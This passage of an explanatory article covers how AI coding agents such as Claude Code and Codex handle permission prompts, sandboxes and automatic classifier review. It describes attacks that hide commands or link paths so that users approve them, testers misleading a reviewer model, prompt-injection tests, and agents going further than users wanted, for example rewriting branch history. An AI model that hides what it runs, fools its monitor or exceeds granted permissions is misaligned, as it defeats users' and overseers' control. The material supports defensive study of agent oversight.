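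Google's red warning did appear in Tracebit's test, but Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default. Users who installed and started it hadn't chosen to give up the main protection.

The remaining protections are the model's own resistance and the prompt. For this user, the researchers have the better argument. If the vendor treats an approval as the user's decision, the prompt has to show what the user is approving. This requirement is modest because it covers only what the program can find out, such as the full command or the real path. The program doesn't have to recognise a malicious project.

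The vendors' case is stronger when the agent runs in a sandbox. If the agent can write only inside the project, the edit to the login keys fails regardless of what the prompt shows. Checkmarx calls sandboxing possibly the best solution but doubts that coding agents can work well inside one. OpenAI (2026) offers a counterexample from its own use of Codex, where managed settings require a sandbox and employees can't override them.

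But many prompts are requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, includes among these requests to run a command with wider permissions or to edit a file outside the permitted folders. If such a prompt misleads the person, approving it removes the protection that was supposed to make the mistake harmless.

### Changes made without an advisory

Anthropic has rejected these reports but improved the prompts they concern. Claude Code now resolves links and warns about them, handles padding and hidden characters better, and withholds some approvals when the person can't read the whole call. Anthropic presented these changes as ordinary fixes and improvements.

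Anthropic's link warnings aren't proof that it accepted the researchers' argument, because it told Wiz that the first one came from an internal review and shipped nine days before Wiz's report. Microsoft also decided whether the behavior was a security flaw separately from whether to improve it. It closed Checkmarx's report but passed it to the Copilot Chat team to look for ways to make the behavior more transparent.

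The label makes little difference to someone whose tools update automatically, because the fix arrives anyway. It matters more in a company that keeps software at a fixed version. Security scanners commonly search for versions with a CVE, and they won't flag an old copy of Claude Code for a flaw mentioned only in the changelog.

### When a classifier answers instead

Many users now see the disputed dialog less often because Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with an automatic check by a second model, called a classifier. Anthropic began making this mode the default for Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, unless a setting or an organization's configuration prevents it.

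Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. This suggests that they read some dialogs, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since people may reject a plan because they want something different.

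In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. (The command on the screen wasn't the one that ran, so the researchers used a false prompt to keep the study safe.)

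Most testers approved the dangerous command even though it was in the prompt, which suggests that better display alone may not protect people. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk. They might have been more careful on their own computers.

Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

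Codex has reduced its prompts in a similar way. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Left the sandbox after the reviewing agent approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
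| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

In manual approval mode, the user would have received 720 prompts instead of three.

### What classifiers miss

Automatic reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

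Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers sometimes misled the Codex reviewer into approving commands, and they don't present the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

In a newer evaluation, Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The classifier could have added little to this result, because even with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average.

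The classifier avoids some of the problems of human review. It processes the command as data rather than as text on a screen, so a carriage return can't hide part of the command, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Anthropic also removes the agent's own messages and its description of each call from the classifier's input so that they can't lead it to a bad decision, but human reviewers still get the description.

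### Which actions still reach a person

In auto mode, Claude Code still asks a person about several kinds of action:

- **Actions covered by an "ask" rule:** users can require a prompt for commands such as `git push`.
- **Tools that require a person's answer:** the supplier of an outside tool can demand one, and an organization can demand one for its connectors.
- **Some file reads:** Claude Code asks about reads from a network path and about the first time its file tools read outside the working directories.
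- **Some writes through links:** it asks if the requested path looks ordinary but leads to a protected file, such as the shell startup file `.zshrc`.
- **Deletions of critical folders:** in the terminal, it asks about `rm` commands that it recognises as aimed at, for example, the home directory, and denies them if nobody answers within two minutes.

The writes through links closely resemble GhostApproval, so a person now decides whether to allow a case that Anthropic placed outside its threat model. However, the documented protected files don't include the list of login keys in Wiz's main example. An edit to that list would normally go to the classifier, which is instructed to block new login keys.

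If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user can also open the list of blocked calls and approve one for a retry. In Codex, the user can approve a denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still deny it. Codex also asks the user directly before its Computer Use feature controls an app.

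Other prompts remain because people choose them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Prompts are therefore becoming rarer, but they remain in work where a wrong answer could do the most harm. People may also pay more attention to rarer prompts, since the testers did better early in their sessions, though even then they approved about five in six of the dangerous commands.

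Some users will see no approval prompts. Since 6 November 2026, Anthropic has offered a Claude Code setting that denies any tool call that would otherwise wait for a person's approval, so the agent can continue without making that call.
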